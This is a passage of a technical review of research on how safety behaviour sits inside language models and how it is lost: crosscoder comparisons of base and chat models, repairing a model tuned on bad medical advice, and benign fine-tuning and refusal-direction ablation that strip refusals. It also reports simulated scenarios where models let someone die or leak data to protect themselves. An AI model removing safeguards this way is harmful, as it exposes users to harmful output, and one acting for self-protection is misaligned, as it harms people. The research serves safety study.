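The pruned models did better when the additional training was harmless. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened the safety of the original chat models. After the same fine-tuning, the pruned versions had lower harm scores than the originals, by 88% in Llama, 59% in Qwen2.5-14B and 32% in Qwen2.5-32B. Removing these weights could limit accidental damage to safety from later training, although much less in the largest model.

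## Comparing the insides of base and chat models

In an ablation experiment, researchers usually choose a behavior and look for the parts of the model that support it. Model diffing doesn't require choosing a behavior in advance, because researchers compare two versions of a model to find whatever training changed inside. This is useful for studying refusal, since the base model doesn't have to refuse anything. Researchers have used it to find several refusal features in a chat model that are largely absent from its base model. But many apparent differences were by-products of the method, and even a real difference may not produce the behavior.

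### How a crosscoder works

The best-known tool for model diffing is the crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is a small separate network that learns to describe the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of features. Ideally, each feature represents a single concept, such as a request for a summary.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied it to Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. They ran both models on the same web pages and conversations and recorded the residual stream at a middle layer, which gives two vectors per token, h(base) and h(chat), of 2,304 numbers each. The crosscoder processes them in two steps:

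1. An encoder reads both vectors and computes one strength, f(j), for each of 73,728 features. Only about 100 of these strengths are above zero at a typical token.
2. A decoder rebuilds each model's vector from the same strengths but with separate output vectors, d(j, base) and d(j, chat):

ĥ(base) = Σ f(j) d(j, base) + b(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σ f(j) d(j, chat) + b(chat)

where the b terms are constants. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until both sums come close to the real activations.

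Since the two models share the strengths, the lengths of the output vectors indicate which model uses a feature. The usual measure is

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d(j, chat)‖ − ‖d(j, base)‖) / max(‖d(j, chat)‖, ‖d(j, base)‖)).

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5, and one with no output in the base model scores 1. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, meaning its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

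### Why many chat-only features were artifacts

The original kind of crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features in Gemma. To keep most features inactive, its training adds a penalty of

Σ f(j) (‖d(j, base)‖ + ‖d(j, chat)‖).

If a concept is present but weaker in the base model, the crosscoder can reduce this penalty by shrinking the base vector to zero, which makes the reconstruction slightly worse. The feature then looks chat-only even though the base model has it too.

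The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 and both of its output vectors have a length of 1. If the feature is shared, the penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. If it is split into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, the total penalty is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1, which is also 4. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs, in which the chat vector of one feature and the base vector of the other had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. The models may therefore represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

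To identify the artifacts, the team tested how well each chat-only feature explains the *base* model's activations. They computed the multiplier β(base) that minimizes

Σ ‖β f(j) d(j, chat) − h(base)‖²

over many tokens, computed β(chat) in the same way, and divided the first by the second. The ratio is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. The table counts a feature as false if the ratio is above 0.6.

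The corrected crosscoder, called BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features, up to a fixed average number per token. Splitting a shared feature in two now uses two places under that limit instead of one, which leaves less room for other features.

| Models compared | Original method: new features (false) | Corrected method: new features (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base and chat | 3,176 (67%) | 134 (1%) |
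| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 (50%) | 97 (13%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 (58%) | 17 (12%) |
| Gemma-2-2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 (96%) | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more RL | 59 (98%) | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows could mean that narrow training mostly reuses existing features, or that the crosscoder missed some new ones. Crosscoders tend to learn shared features because their capacity is limited and a feature that helps reconstruct both models is more useful than one that helps reconstruct only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this tendency by reserving some features for each model. On synthetic data, where the concepts exclusive to each model are known, their crosscoder found more of them, though usually with more false positives. It still had trouble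 in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions.

### Refusal features in the chat model

Several of the 134 features in Gemma concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a remark about disliking French people. Another does the reverse and seems to detect stereotypes. Two more respond to sensitive or harmful content more broadly, and a fifth becomes active after the model has already refused. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that a chat model has several refusal directions that overlap only partly.

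The team also describes chat-only features that respond to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, or questions about the model's own feelings. Another tracks how long an answer the user wants.

To test whether the refusal features affect behavior, Minder and colleagues added them to the chat model's activations while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the feature for harmful instructions, the model said that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then discussed how to make cheese. The features can evidently start a refusal, but in this example they didn't produce a complete one. The team didn't remove the features, so it is unknown whether the model needs them to refuse real harmful requests.

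Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with a chat model with a different architecture and unexpectedly found a feature for refusals on copyright grounds. Adding the feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work.

This feature is unusual. Most features their method assigned to only one model captured no meaningful difference in behavior, and they recommend the method only as a first screening. They also warn that a model can lack one representation of a concept and still have the concept in another form.

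### How much of the difference the features explain

Minder and colleagues also measured how well the crosscoder's features turn base activations into chat activations. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model's remaining layers, which changed the predictions. They then used the features to make those activations more like the chat model's and measured how much this reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact chat model's predictions.

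Using all of the features reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens. For those early tokens, the team also ranked the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the corrected crosscoder. The top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%, so Δ does identify features that matter for the divergence.

The crosscoder still misses a lot. Its reconstruction error is the part of the chat activations that the features don't describe. Over whole responses, inserting only this error reduced the divergence slightly more than inserting the features did. (The two reductions add up to more than 100% because their effects overlap.) Near the start of a response, the features reduced the divergence much more than the error did.

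The percentages also cover only part of what post-training changed. Every condition used the chat model's later layers to complete the computation, so 59% is a share of the difference made by the first half of the network, not of the whole difference between the base and chat models.

Much of this difference arises at a few positions. The divergence was more than three times as large near the start of a response as on average. In addition, 40% of the chat-only features are mainly active on the formatting tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's. Using chat activations at those tokens and base activations everywhere else worked at least as well as using the top half of the features. The concentration near the start may help explain why prefilling gets around refusal so easily.

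### Late layers that depend on early ones

Base and chat models often appear to differ most in their late layers. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared layers by their nearest neighbors. For each text in a collection, they found the ten others with the most similar activations in each layer, then counted how many of those ten two layers shared. The base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B agreed well at all depths on web text, but agreed much less in the later layers on prompts that test instruction following.

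A difference between the base and chat models that is visible in late layers may have started much earlier, because the residual stream carries forward everything that earlier layers have added. Such a difference therefore doesn't show that instruction following is located in the late layers.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. (This is a different Zhou from the one whose team altered attention heads in Llama 2.) The experiment used five pairs of base and chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, cut at about 60% of their depth. Both models in a pair received the same 600 prompts, and Zhou looked at the first token on which their predictions differed. The outcome Y is the logit of the chat model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. If the first label gives the source of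 the early layers and the second the source of the late layers, the interaction is

[Y(chat, chat) − Y(chat, base)] − [Y(base, chat) − Y(base, base)].

| Early layers from | Effect of switching to the chat model's late layers | Chat model's token becomes the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.759 logits | 22.3% |
| Chat model | +2.439 logits | 51.3% |

The late layers do not contain all of instruction following, because they had less than a third of their usual effect when their input came from the base model. The interaction between the late layers and their input averages 1.680 logits and is positive in all five pairs, from 1.25 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 in Mistral-7B.

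Rearranging the terms shows that the early layers also contribute the same 1.680 logits more when the chat model's late layers follow them. This part of the effect therefore comes from the combination of early and late layers. Researchers who change only the late layers of a chat model could easily attribute all of it to those layers.

The late layers of the joined network receive input unlike what they received in training, which could distort the result. If post-training had only rotated the axes of the activation space, the late layers would process the base model's activations incorrectly for reasons unrelated to instruction following. Zhou checked this by fitting a rotation between the two models, and the interaction barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. It also stayed positive when the cut was anywhere from 40% of the depth to just before the last layer. A more complicated mismatch could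 still explain some of the interaction.

Measuring at the first token where the models disagree inflates the result somewhat, because the models differ there by definition. The interaction was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. The evidence about refusal is only indirect, because just 75 of the prompts were harmful requests and the averages combine them with the other prompts.

### Some training does stay in the late layers

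Not all further training produces this interaction. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics. On math prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when paired with the base model's early layers and 3.28 when paired with its own. Further training on code also produced no interaction on general prompts, even though the model got better at predicting code.

The Tulu models, successive checkpoints from the same base, show the opposite trend. On a larger set of prompts, the interaction grew from 0.46 logits after SFT to 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 after RL. In OLMo, too, some of the largest changes in how easily researchers could remove refusals and harmful answers came after SFT. But Tulu's later checkpoints may differ more from the base model overall, which would make any such measure larger.

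To find a cause, Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical responses in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One model in each pair learned to respond to ordinary instructions, and the other to meaningless codes such as "DAX". Both followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. The interaction was higher with codes than with ordinary instructions in all six pairs, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

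A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers already process an instruction like "answer in JSON", while a new code requires them to learn something too. The size of the effect is uncertain. In Qwen it ranged from 3.1 to 9.5 logits between training runs, and the average was 2.2 when counting only the correct token's logit. Two of the three Llama models trained on codes still had a negative interaction, so new codes don't always make the late layers dependent on the early ones. But the experiment shows that two models can give the same responses while dividing the computation differently between their layers.

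### Repairing a model with 17 heads

In an August 2026 experiment posted on a forum, one researcher used the differences between two models to repair the harmful one. The good model was the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the harmful one was a copy fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The fine-tuning trained a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged.

The researcher divided the network into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers. To test a part, the researcher ran both models on the same prompt and replaced that part's output in the harmful model with the output of the same part in the good model. The researcher first screened the parts one at a time on multiple-choice medical questions, then added the best ones to a set as long as the score improved and performance on a general science test didn't drop. The final set contained 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19,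 and no MLP slices.

A language model then judged written answers to 36 new medical questions, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the good model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
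| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Intervention on one crosscoder feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

The direction in the table is the average difference between the two models' activations. The crosscoder had found no feature that belonged only to the harmful model, and the closest candidate responded to formatting tokens. Minder and colleagues' corrected crosscoder also found no new features after medical training.

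The experiment is small, with only one training run per model, and no doctor checked the answers. One unsafe answer in 36 is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 15%. Copying 17 random heads improved the multiple-choice score much less, but the researcher didn't test random heads on written answers. In a harmful version of Llama-3.1-8B, copying 14 parts raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the good model. That worked only after the researcher loosened a setting that had stopped the search too early.

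The result also doesn't show that the harmful behavior was located in those 17 heads. The good model's heads computed their outputs from those of its earlier layers, so copying them also brought in the effects of those layers. The researcher reports that the fine-tuning had targeted MLP layers, yet the search selected only heads. Overall, how much the fine-tuning had changed a part was barely correlated with how much copying that part helped (a rank correlation of −0.17).

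Adding the direction to the good model tested whether the direction is sufficient to produce unsafe answers. On multiple-choice questions, the model's preference for safe answers fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size left it at 19.9. But the model's written answers changed much less. Of 15 answers, two were unsafe, compared with one for the random direction and none without intervention. The logits alone would have overstated the effect, just as the first token of a response can overstate how much refusal an ablation has removed.

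### What diffing adds to ablation

One way to ablate part of a chat model is to replace it with the same part of its base model. This removes only what post-training added to that part, whereas setting the part to zero also removes what it did before post-training. Replacement therefore comes closer to measuring how a behavior depends on post-training, and it causes less general damage.

Removing part of a model and removing only post-training's changes to that part can give opposite answers. Llama 2's refusals relied on attention, since altering one head broke most of them, but they depended little on post-training's changes to attention, since the base model's attention weights worked nearly as well. A search for differences between the base and chat models would have been unlikely to select that head, and it could just as easily miss the layers that mathematics depends on, which were the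 same before and after post-training.

A difference between two models is a good candidate for ablation, but it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the behavior. In the repair experiment, one direction clearly differed between the two models, yet removing it left half of the answers unsafe and adding it produced almost no harmful advice. The refusal features in Gemma have been tested only by adding them, on a question about cheese.

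## Undoing safety training with further fine-tuning

When an ablation makes a behavior disappear, further training can help show whether the model has lost the behavior or only stopped showing it. If the behavior returns after much less training than a model that never had it would need, the network must have kept most of what the behavior requires. Orgad and colleagues, for instance, used pruning to remove harmful answers, and fine-tuning on 30 examples partly restored them.

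Safety training may remove a model's tendency to answer harmful requests or only suppress it, and later fine-tuning may likewise remove the refusals or only suppress them. The evidence suggests suppression in both cases, but some of the best-known experiments don't include a comparison with a model that never had the behavior.

### A wrapper over an old skill

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on constructed tasks, so they knew exactly which skills each model had. Some models learned to count how often a letter appears in a string, practicing almost entirely with the letter *a*. The team then fine-tuned them to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. A model can get these right by counting the *a*'s and adding one. The models seem to have learned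 this shortcut, because they did well on strings with this pattern and failed on strings without it.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old skill, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small change such as adding one. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a*'s and made it worse at counting *b*'s. A linear classifier could still recover the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's activations.

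The team then retrained the models to count *a*'s. Models that had practiced both letters in pretraining recovered the skill within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely seen *b*, and so relied on the shortcut, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count only *b*'s needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The old skill therefore shortened retraining by only about a third in the models with the clearest wrapper.

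Another of their experiments is closer to safety training because the fine-tuning was meant to stop a behavior. The team trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to avoid twists. After one kind of fine-tuning, 12% of the stories still had a twist. Retraining raised this to 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300. A model that had never seen twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% and 44% after the same numbers of steps. These figures are rough, since nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each comes from about 16 stories. But the training loss also fell much faster in the models that had once written twists.

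Jain and colleagues warned that people could accidentally remove a model's "safety wrapper" by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. None of their models had any safety training, so this was a prediction. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports a similar effect in large language models. Inserting activations from a model's earlier version into the fine-tuned model can reverse the trained behavior, even though the remaining fine-tuned layers still produce the response.

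### Elasticity

The wrapper account describes how shallow the changes from fine-tuning can be, but not why they are easy to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the reason is that alignment uses far less data than pretraining. The argument relies on the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives a token the probability p, a compression program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training minimizes the total number of bits, so a model is in effect a compression scheme for its training data. A scheme with limited capacity should favor the largest dataset, which is the pretraining data.

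Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. According to their theorem, adding a small amount of other data changes the model's fit to the two datasets at very different rates:

rate of change for alignment data ≈ constant × k × rate of change for pretraining data.

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, further fine-tuning changes the model's fit to the alignment data on the order of 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak one much further. They call this property *elasticity* and divide it into *resistance* and *rebound*. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that the more deeply aligned a model is, the faster it returns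 toward that distribution when fine-tuned in the opposite direction.

Later work, including *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, uses elasticity as a theoretical foundation. But the theorem is only loosely connected to real fine-tuning, because it describes a model fitted to all the datasets together, whereas a model being fine-tuned usually no longer sees its pretraining data. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common texts and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

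The paper also seems to contain a sign error. It defines the measure of fit as a constant minus the compression rate, so higher values should mean better compression, but it then treats higher values as worse. Taken literally, the theorem would mean that unrelated data improves the fit to both datasets.

### Training forward and backward

To demonstrate resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. Each checkpoint then answered new prompts. They trained the first checkpoint on the second's answers (forward) and the second on the first's (backward), and compared the training losses. They did the same for the other pairs of checkpoints, with three Llama models and three datasets.

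The loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. The largest gap was between 0.2268 and 0.3229, and the smallest was between 0.1719 and 0.1721. On the safety data, the gap was below 3% in six of nine comparisons. The team reports no error bars, so the smallest gaps are weak evidence on their own, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be noise alone.

The result agrees with the theory, but two simpler explanations would also predict it. One is that the later checkpoint had already trained on all the data used to train the earlier one, while the earlier checkpoint had never seen the second part of the data. The earlier checkpoint's answers should therefore be easier to learn, regardless of the size of the pretraining data.

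The other is that some answers are more predictable than others. Before any training, the expected loss of model i on answers sampled from model j is

loss = H(j) + KL(j ‖ i),

where H(j) is the entropy of model j's answers and KL is the divergence between the two models. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 in both directions, and the entropy is 0.15 for the first checkpoint and 0.19 for the second. The backward loss is then 0.16 and the forward loss is 0.20, though neither direction involves a larger change. Measuring each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would show how much of the gap comes from entropy.

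The rebound experiments are better evidence. The team trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the initial training started with higher scores, but their scores dropped faster and ended lower. The higher starting scores can't explain the lower final ones.

The initial drop was also faster in later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This test is the most relevant because it varies the amount of pretraining data. But a model with more pretraining may simply learn anything new faster, including unsafe behavior. The team also didn't measure whether the effect grows in proportion to the data, which is the theory's most distinctive claim.

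### An alternative explanation for rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without referring to the size of the pretraining data. Let p be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest version of their theory, the change in p during fine-tuning is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (pull of the new data + rebound), with rebound = −p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ².

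Here aᵢ is the probability that the next token is i in an aligned answer, and bᵢ is the same for a non-aligned answer. Each sum of squares is 1 if every answer of that kind continues with the same token, and 0.1 if the answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. Suppose p is 0.95 and the non-aligned answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. If the aligned answers are refusals that all start with the same token, the rebound is −0.95 + 0.005, or about −0.95. If the refusals are also spread evenly over ten tokens, it is only −0.09. Refusals that all start the same way should therefore be easier to undo than varied ones. When p is low, the rebound can become positive, so a misaligned model should rebound as well.

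Their experiments fit both predictions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B base models to refuse, using datasets whose refusals ranged from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles. The models trained on template refusals started out as safe as the others but lost their safety faster, even when the later training used only ordinary instructions. In a separate experiment, models that had become broadly misaligned returned to normal after a few steps of benign training.

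Huang and colleagues also trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their safety scores were close to the original level, and then repeated the safety training. Models that had a longer first round relearned faster, although all the models started the last round with about the same score. This difference suggests that the reversal hid the effects of the earlier training without erasing them. A pull toward pretraining alone doesn't explain it. The team can't measure the two forces in a large model, so these experiments test only the theory's qualitative predictions.

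### How 100 ordinary examples weaken refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data contains nothing harmful, as Wei and colleagues found with Llama 2. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers tested each model as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows the effect of fine-tuning all the weights on 100 general instructions. The last column is the share of above-chance MMLU accuracy that each model kept.

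| Model | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Above-chance MMLU kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 69% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 66% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 58% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 91% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 94% |
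| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 90% |

Guo and colleagues' description of the loss of general ability as mild is fair for Qwen but not for the Llama models, which lost about a third or more of their above-chance accuracy. Refusal still declined more than general ability in both, so the fragility is selective, but the gap is much smaller than when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction.

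Fine-tuning had much less effect when the team trained only a small add-on to the weights, a common method called LoRA. After 100 examples, compliance was 2% to 25% in the Llama models and below 5% in the Qwen models, with almost no loss on MMLU. After 5,000 examples, it reached 31% to 59% in Llama and 9% to 21% in Qwen.

Safety training with DPO gave no better protection against further fine-tuning than SFT did. After DPO, a Llama model complied with no harmful requests. It complied with 67% after further fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and with 68% after fine-tuning on 5,000.

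The type of ordinary data matters too. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned copies of eight chat models, mostly with LoRA. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. Most of the increase came from data that teaches a model to follow instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 1,600 such examples raised compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, depending on the dataset and random seed. After the same number of math or medical questions, it stayed at or below 1.4%. But narrow tasks aren't always safe, since math problems did weaken refusal in OLMo-2-13B.

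### Why refusal returns so quickly

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, restoring refusal took fewer examples than removing it. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Even without further training, starting the response with "I'm sorry" lowered compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

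The quick loss and the quick recovery both suggest that the model can still recognize harmful requests. A hundred ordinary instructions contain no information about which requests are harmful, so training on them is unlikely to erase this ability. It could more easily weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing. Ten example refusals are too few to teach a model about fraud, malware, weapons and every other kind of harm. If the model then refuses many kinds of harmful requests, it could probably recognize them already.

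The argument from recovery has two gaps. First, a model could also reach 0% compliance by refusing nearly everything, and the team's benchmarks of general ability don't measure how often the recovered models refuse harmless requests. Recovery may have had side effects, since accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell by 11 to 13 points in two of the recovered models. Second, Guo and colleagues didn't test how many examples a model without any safety training would need, and refusing may simply be easy to learn. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* partly fills this second gap with a relearning experiment, in which models with more past safety training relearned faster.

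Guo and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the Llama model by decoding each layer's activations just before the first word of the answer, as if they were the final output. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew in the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance grew more. This fits the idea that fine-tuning masks refusal without erasing it.

Another of their results is less informative. Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal. They take this as evidence that the last layer causes the change, but the model computes its logits directly from that output, so copying it would restore nearly all of that preference no matter which layer the change began in.

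They also measured how sensitive refusals are to small weight changes. Moving the weights a distance α in the most sensitive direction changes the model's responses by about ½λα², where λ is the curvature in that direction. In the last layer's MLP, λ rose 11.2-fold for refusals after fine-tuning on 100 examples, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. The extra safety training had first lowered λ about a hundredfold in most layers, but the model still lost most of its refusals, so low curvature evidently gave little protection.

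### Reading harmfulness from the activations

Cao and colleagues tested more directly whether fine-tuned models still represent harmfulness. For each original chat model, they trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the activations. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned copies and measured

retention = d′(fine-tuned) / d′(original),

where d′ is the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by their standard deviation. A retention of 1 means that the classifier separates the requests as well as before.

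At the last token of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 copies, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, median retention was 0.38 in the copies with weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others. Retention there was lower in copies whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). Within a single model, the activations for the requests it answered had also moved furthest toward the harmless side.

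Some of this change is unrelated to harm, since a classifier for the length of the request also lost accuracy at that token, though its losses matched the loss of refusal less closely. The classifiers may also have relied partly on differences in style, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. The contrast was smaller but still clear on requests from new sources, where median retention in the copies with weakened refusal was 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer.

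The experiment shows that the model still has information about whether a request is harmful, but not that it uses this information. It also doesn't show that the safety training survived, because base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The information that survives best may come from pretraining, while fine-tuning weakens its link to refusal, which post-training strengthens.

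### Behavior installed before the usual fine-tuning

If later training mostly weakens what a model learned last, it might help to teach a behavior earlier, such as during midtraining, a phase between pretraining and post-training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) compared how often two published versions of Qwen3-32B chose to let someone die or to leak data in simulated scenarios. The developers had fine-tuned both versions to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence, which should make them less inclined to protect themselves. One version had first gone through midtraining on documents about this philosophy.

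The two researchers then trained both versions on ordinary instructions and measured how much of the improvement disappeared:

share lost = (rate after − rate before) / (rate of original model − rate before).

At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement, compared with 39% for the midtrained version. For example, if the original model misbehaved in 40% of cases and both versions started at 10%, these losses would raise their rates to about 36% and 22%, respectively. Accuracy on difficult science questions rose during the same training, so a test of general ability would not have revealed these losses.

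Each version was trained only once, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat the result as evidence of the direction of the effect, not a precise estimate of its size. The midtrained version also received more total training on the philosophy, so its advantage may come from the amount of that training rather than the timing. Qwen3-32B is a chat model, so this "midtraining" came after Qwen's own post-training but before the new fine-tuning.

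The ordinary instructions weren't neutral either, because the original Qwen model had written the answers. Training on them directly taught both versions to respond like the original, so the erosion is less surprising and is only weak evidence for the built-in pull that elasticity describes.

The order of training made a large difference in related experiments on the same model. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers into the philosophy training from the start, the model misbehaved in 4% of cases. In a separate run, they added such answers only after the philosophy training, and the model misbehaved in 41% of cases, about as often as the original model.

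## Training safety to survive the loss of components

Ordinary safety training never removes parts of the model, so it does little to encourage a backup mechanism for refusal. The fragility in the earlier experiments may therefore come from how developers do post-training rather than from post-training itself. Researchers have tested this by varying the safety data, and by removing directions or neurons during training so that the model has to learn to refuse without them. The evidence on data is weak. Training with components removed makes refusal much more robust to the same kinds of removal later, although some of the resulting models also refuse more harmless requests.

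### Six models with different safety data

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested six versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open-weight model. An earlier project, Safety Pretraining, had built them to compare ways of making training data safer. The first version was trained on an unfiltered mix of text, and the second only on text that classifiers rated as safe. The third combined the safe text with harmful passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones. The fourth added tags that mark harmful content to that combination, the fifth added example refusals instead, and the sixth added both.

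For comparison, the team included four ordinary chat models: the standard SmolLM2, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GLM-4-9B. They computed a refusal direction for each of the ten models and projected it out. Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the ablation, and GPT-5 judged which responses were refusals. On a small sample, its judgments correlated with those of human annotators at 0.98, compared with about 0.75 for phrase matching.

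Of the six versions, the one trained with all the safety data lost the fewest refusals of harmful requests. The version with rewritten text and tags also changed little, and adding example refusals to the rewritten text reduced the loss. The version with only safe and rewritten text refused the most harmful requests while intact but answered many of them after the ablation, so an intact model's refusal rate was a poor predictor of how well its refusals survived. The two versions without rewritten text also lost refusals, and the standard SmolLM2 lost them sharply.

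Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads safety through the model, while training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. The experiment can't support the claim about refusals, because none of the six versions used refusals as its only safety data. The version that included refusals was among the less fragile ones.

The ranking is also uncertain. With 50 requests, a refusal rate of 80% has a sampling error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the paper reports no error bars. The names of the published models suggest that the version with all the data went through a different round of instruction tuning than the other five, so its advantage may not come from the safety data alone.

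### A weak edit can make a model look sturdy

Qwen3-14B lost no refusals. Either its refusals don't depend on a single direction, or the edit removed the wrong one. *Addition by Subtraction* gives some reason to suspect the edit. It reports that after a refusal direction was removed from the smaller Qwen3-4B, the model's answers to harmful requests scored 0.70 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The two models differ in size, so this result doesn't settle the question, but it makes it unlikely that all Qwen3 models keep refusing after such an edit.

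Agnihotri and colleagues' description of their edit also raises doubts. They say they centered the activations on harmful and harmless requests separately, then took the main axis of variation. Taken literally, this procedure discards the average difference between the two groups, which normally defines the refusal direction, and keeps whatever varies most within each group, such as topic or length. For example, if two harmful requests have activations of 9 and 11 along some direction, and two harmless requests have 1 and 3, the group averages differ by 8. After centering, each group has activations of −1 and +1, so the averages no longer differ.

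The code may differ from the description, and the edit did remove many refusals from Llama-3.3 and the standard SmolLM2. But the edit may have worked better in some models than in others, and the most robust SmolLM2 version could be one where it worked badly. Adding each direction to the model's activations on harmless requests would have shown whether that direction controls refusal in that model. The paper doesn't report this test, a control using a random direction, or a measure of general ability.

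### DeepRefusal: removing one direction at random

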